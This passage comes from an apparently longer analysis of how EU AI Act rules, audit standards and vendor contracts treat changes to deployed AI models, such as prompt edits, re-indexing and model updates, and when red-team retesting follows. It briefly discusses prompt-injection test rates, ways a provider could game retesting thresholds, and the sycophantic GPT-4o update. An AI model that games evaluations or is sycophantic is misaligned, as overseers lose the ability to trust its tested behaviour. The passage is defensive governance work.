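A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces the rule that a substantially modified system must undergo a new assessment, even if the same organisation continues to use it.

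The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Those requirements include security. Zhou and colleagues note that Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning and adversarial examples. A prompt edit that made a recruitment assistant much easier to manipulate could therefore affect compliance, even if the assistant still ranked honest applicants as well as before.

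The Act also allows for changes planned in advance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that a system may keep learning after release without a new assessment, provided that the provider determined the changes beforehand and the assessment covered them. This exception is for systems that adapt automatically, so it doesn't obviously cover an employee's prompt edit, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind. For example, the documentation for a recruitment assistant could state that a new model version goes live only if hidden instructions in CVs succeed in fewer than 1 per cent of a specified set of tests. An upgrade within that limit would have a good chance of counting as planned, although no court or regulator seems to have confirmed this.

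Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a retailer that buys a high-risk system to screen job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis, that is likely to be a substantial modification. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version and the accuracy changes significantly, whether that is a substantial modification depends on whether the change was anticipated in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

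Schnurr proposes that official guidelines on substantial modification cover new data sources, replaced filters and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". The European Commission was still preparing those guidelines when the paper appeared in June 2026. The paper is from CERRE, a research centre whose series on the subject had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Those companies may prefer a narrow definition, but the Act's wording clearly leaves the uncertainty Schnurr describes.

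A change to one system can also undermine the assessment of another, even if the first system's assessment remains valid. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. If the vendor recalibrates the first system under a plan that its assessment already covered, the second may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it and neither system, considered alone, has undergone a substantial modification.

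Draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has a more practical test for security. Among other things, it considers whether a software update introduces new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios or changes the likelihood of known risks. By that test, adding case notes to the shop's index would matter more than adding another page of its own returns policy, because strangers wrote part of the notes. Schnurr thinks the AI Act could use the same method, but not the same thresholds.

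### Who is responsible after the change

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a company becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that specific system, but must supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing.

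The original provider does not have this duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A shop that ignored such a clause and used a general assistant to judge creditworthiness would have to do the assessment without the provider's help.

The article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article doesn't state what happens when a supplier's unannounced model update changes a system that someone else has already assessed.

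Under separate rules, a company that retrains a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes substitute thresholds in the European Commission's guidelines. For the most capable models, the substitute threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Editing a prompt or adding documents to an index involves no training, so neither can reach the threshold.

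### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The code is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to keep their model documentation current, including for updated versions. Those with the most capable models also promise to revise their safety reports if something materially undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so they are of limited use to a company deciding whether to retest.

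Abraham and Bucknall object that the Act and the code often use words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a provider has to disclose a change or re-evaluate the model. The computing threshold doesn't fill this gap, since it mainly concerns retraining. OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025 changed the service for everyone who used that model in ChatGPT and required no training.

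### Microsoft's schedule for red teaming

Guidance from vendors can be more specific than the standards. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends scanning high-risk agents every quarter and others every six months as a reasonable start. It also recommends scans after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new MCP connection. Each scan should include both the original attacks and any developed since the last scan. Microsoft says that edited system prompts and new documents can also introduce vulnerabilities, but leaves customers to decide when such a change is significant.

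Microsoft also sells the software that schedules these scans, but its advice is reasonable. It may not be strict enough for an assistant that changes as often as the shop's. At the invented rates used earlier, the chance that every finding still held was 38 per cent after three months and would be about 15 per cent after six.

### What the three changes trigger

In the table, "silent" means the text doesn't address this kind of change, and "judgement" means the organisation has to decide whether the change is important enough.

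| Rule | Prompt edit | Nightly re-indexing | Provider's model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, if the assistant is in scope | Silent; judgement | Silent; hardly ever a new test | Silent; judgement, though a new version may well count |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | No new review | No new review | No new review |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | No new review; the auditor may check approvals later | No new review; the auditor may check approvals later | No new review; controls may not cover suppliers' changes |
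| FedRAMP | Silent; usually routine, judgement | Silent; usually routine | Notice for an added model; silent on unannounced updates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Judgement; new risk assessment if significant | Judgement; same | Judgement; same |
| NIST's AI framework | No fixed trigger | No fixed trigger | No fixed trigger |
| AI Act, refund assistant | No, unless it gains a high-risk purpose | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk system (from December 2027) | Silent; judgement | Silent; judgement | Silent; judgement |
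| General-Purpose AI Code | Doesn't apply to the shop | Doesn't apply to the shop | The model's provider updates its documents; no duty for the shop |
| Microsoft's guidance | Judgement | Judgement | Extra scan after an upgrade |

The shop could comply with every requirement in the table and still run a configuration that nobody had attacked in a test. The rules that come closest to requiring a test after a model update also depend on the shop knowing about the update.

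Zhou and colleagues mapped seven groups of frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework, the AI Act, Chinese rules and the OWASP list of risks in language model applications. None requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. Several address supply chain risks, but only from malicious components such as a poisoned model, so they do not cover a provider replacing one sound model with another.

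The ratings involve some judgement, and the mapping leaves out PCI DSS, SOC 2 and FedRAMP. Agencies learn about some new models through FedRAMP notices, but a notice is the company's own statement, and an agency can't use it to check which model produced a response.

### Proposed triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers for model providers. A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation if benchmark results or refusals moved past a set threshold, or if a dangerous ability appeared. A drift trigger would require updated documentation if the replies to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted too far. A component trigger would require a log entry within a fixed time whenever the provider changed a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer.

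The component trigger seems the most useful for deployers because nobody has to measure a change's effect first. OpenAI's standard evaluations found nothing wrong with the sycophantic GPT-4o, so a capability trigger might well have missed that update. A component log would have listed the prompt edit that followed, as well as Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to lower Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. But the list of components doesn't clearly include the code that picks each token, which caused one of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025.

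Deployers as well as providers could object to the cost of such rules, but a deployer's cost depends on what a trigger requires. It took about 770 attempts with each wording to distinguish the friendlier prompt's 3 per cent success rate from the old 1 per cent. At 3 cents a run, that test costs about $46, which the shop could afford after every edit. At $5 a run, it costs $7,700. Most shops could not afford a human penetration test after each of eight monthly edits. The objection is therefore much stronger against a full review for every change than against a log entry or a small automated test.

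Rules about changes can also delay security fixes. Thirty business days, or about six weeks, is a long time to leave a vulnerability like EchoLeak open. In an emergency, FedRAMP lets companies make even transformative changes first, then send the notices and complete the assessment afterwards. Schnurr points out that EU product rules can treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A fix that makes a filter stricter might qualify, but the company would still need to check that the fix hadn't weakened something else.

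Companies can also game thresholds. If a rule requires a new evaluation when an attack success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points, a provider could release four updates that each add 2 points, raising the rate by 8 points without triggering an evaluation. As with daily monitoring, the remedy is to compare each update with a fixed baseline, in this case the last version that had a full evaluation. It is harder to stop a provider from training its model to do well on the reference tests while the model's behaviour drifts in areas the tests don't cover. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but concede that neither would eliminate the problem.

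### Contract terms a deployer can seek

Since the rules leave so much open, the shop may get more from its contract with the model provider. These terms would address the changes that its own staff can't see or control:

| Term | What it gives the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A pinned version until an agreed date | Time to plan reviews around upgrades | Filters, routing and serving software can still change |
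| Notice of retirement, with old and new versions available together | A side-by-side test before the switch | The old version still ends |
| An error instead of a redirect after retirement | No untested replacement answers customers | The assistant stops if the shop misses the date |
| Dated notice of changes to filters, hidden prompts and routing | A signal to rerun the attack tests | Notice of an urgent fix may come afterwards |
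| Permission to run security tests and share results with an auditor | Protection against a ban on benchmarking | The provider may limit the kinds of attack |
| A right to leave without penalty if a retest fails | A remedy when the new version is worse | The shop still has to find another model |

The notice period should be long enough to review the system and fix any problems found. If the shop needs six weeks to arrange and complete a review, Anthropic's standard minimum of 60 days' notice before retiring a model leaves 18 days for fixes and retesting.

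Written permission to test is worth getting. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking." They also note that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Even if no provider would enforce such a clause against the shop, it could worry the shop's auditor.

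A small company probably can't negotiate any of this and will have to compare providers' standard terms. Companies with high-risk systems will have a stronger argument once the rules apply, because Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers. The AI Office may also publish free, voluntary template contract terms. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that companies that modify a general-purpose model themselves settle responsibilities by contract, since the Act doesn't always make clear who bears them.

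The shop has more bargaining power with the people it hires. It can ask its penetration testers to record the configuration that produced each finding and to include in their price one retest after a model upgrade. It can also require the parcel carrier to submit any new description of its tracking tool for approval before the assistant's model receives it.
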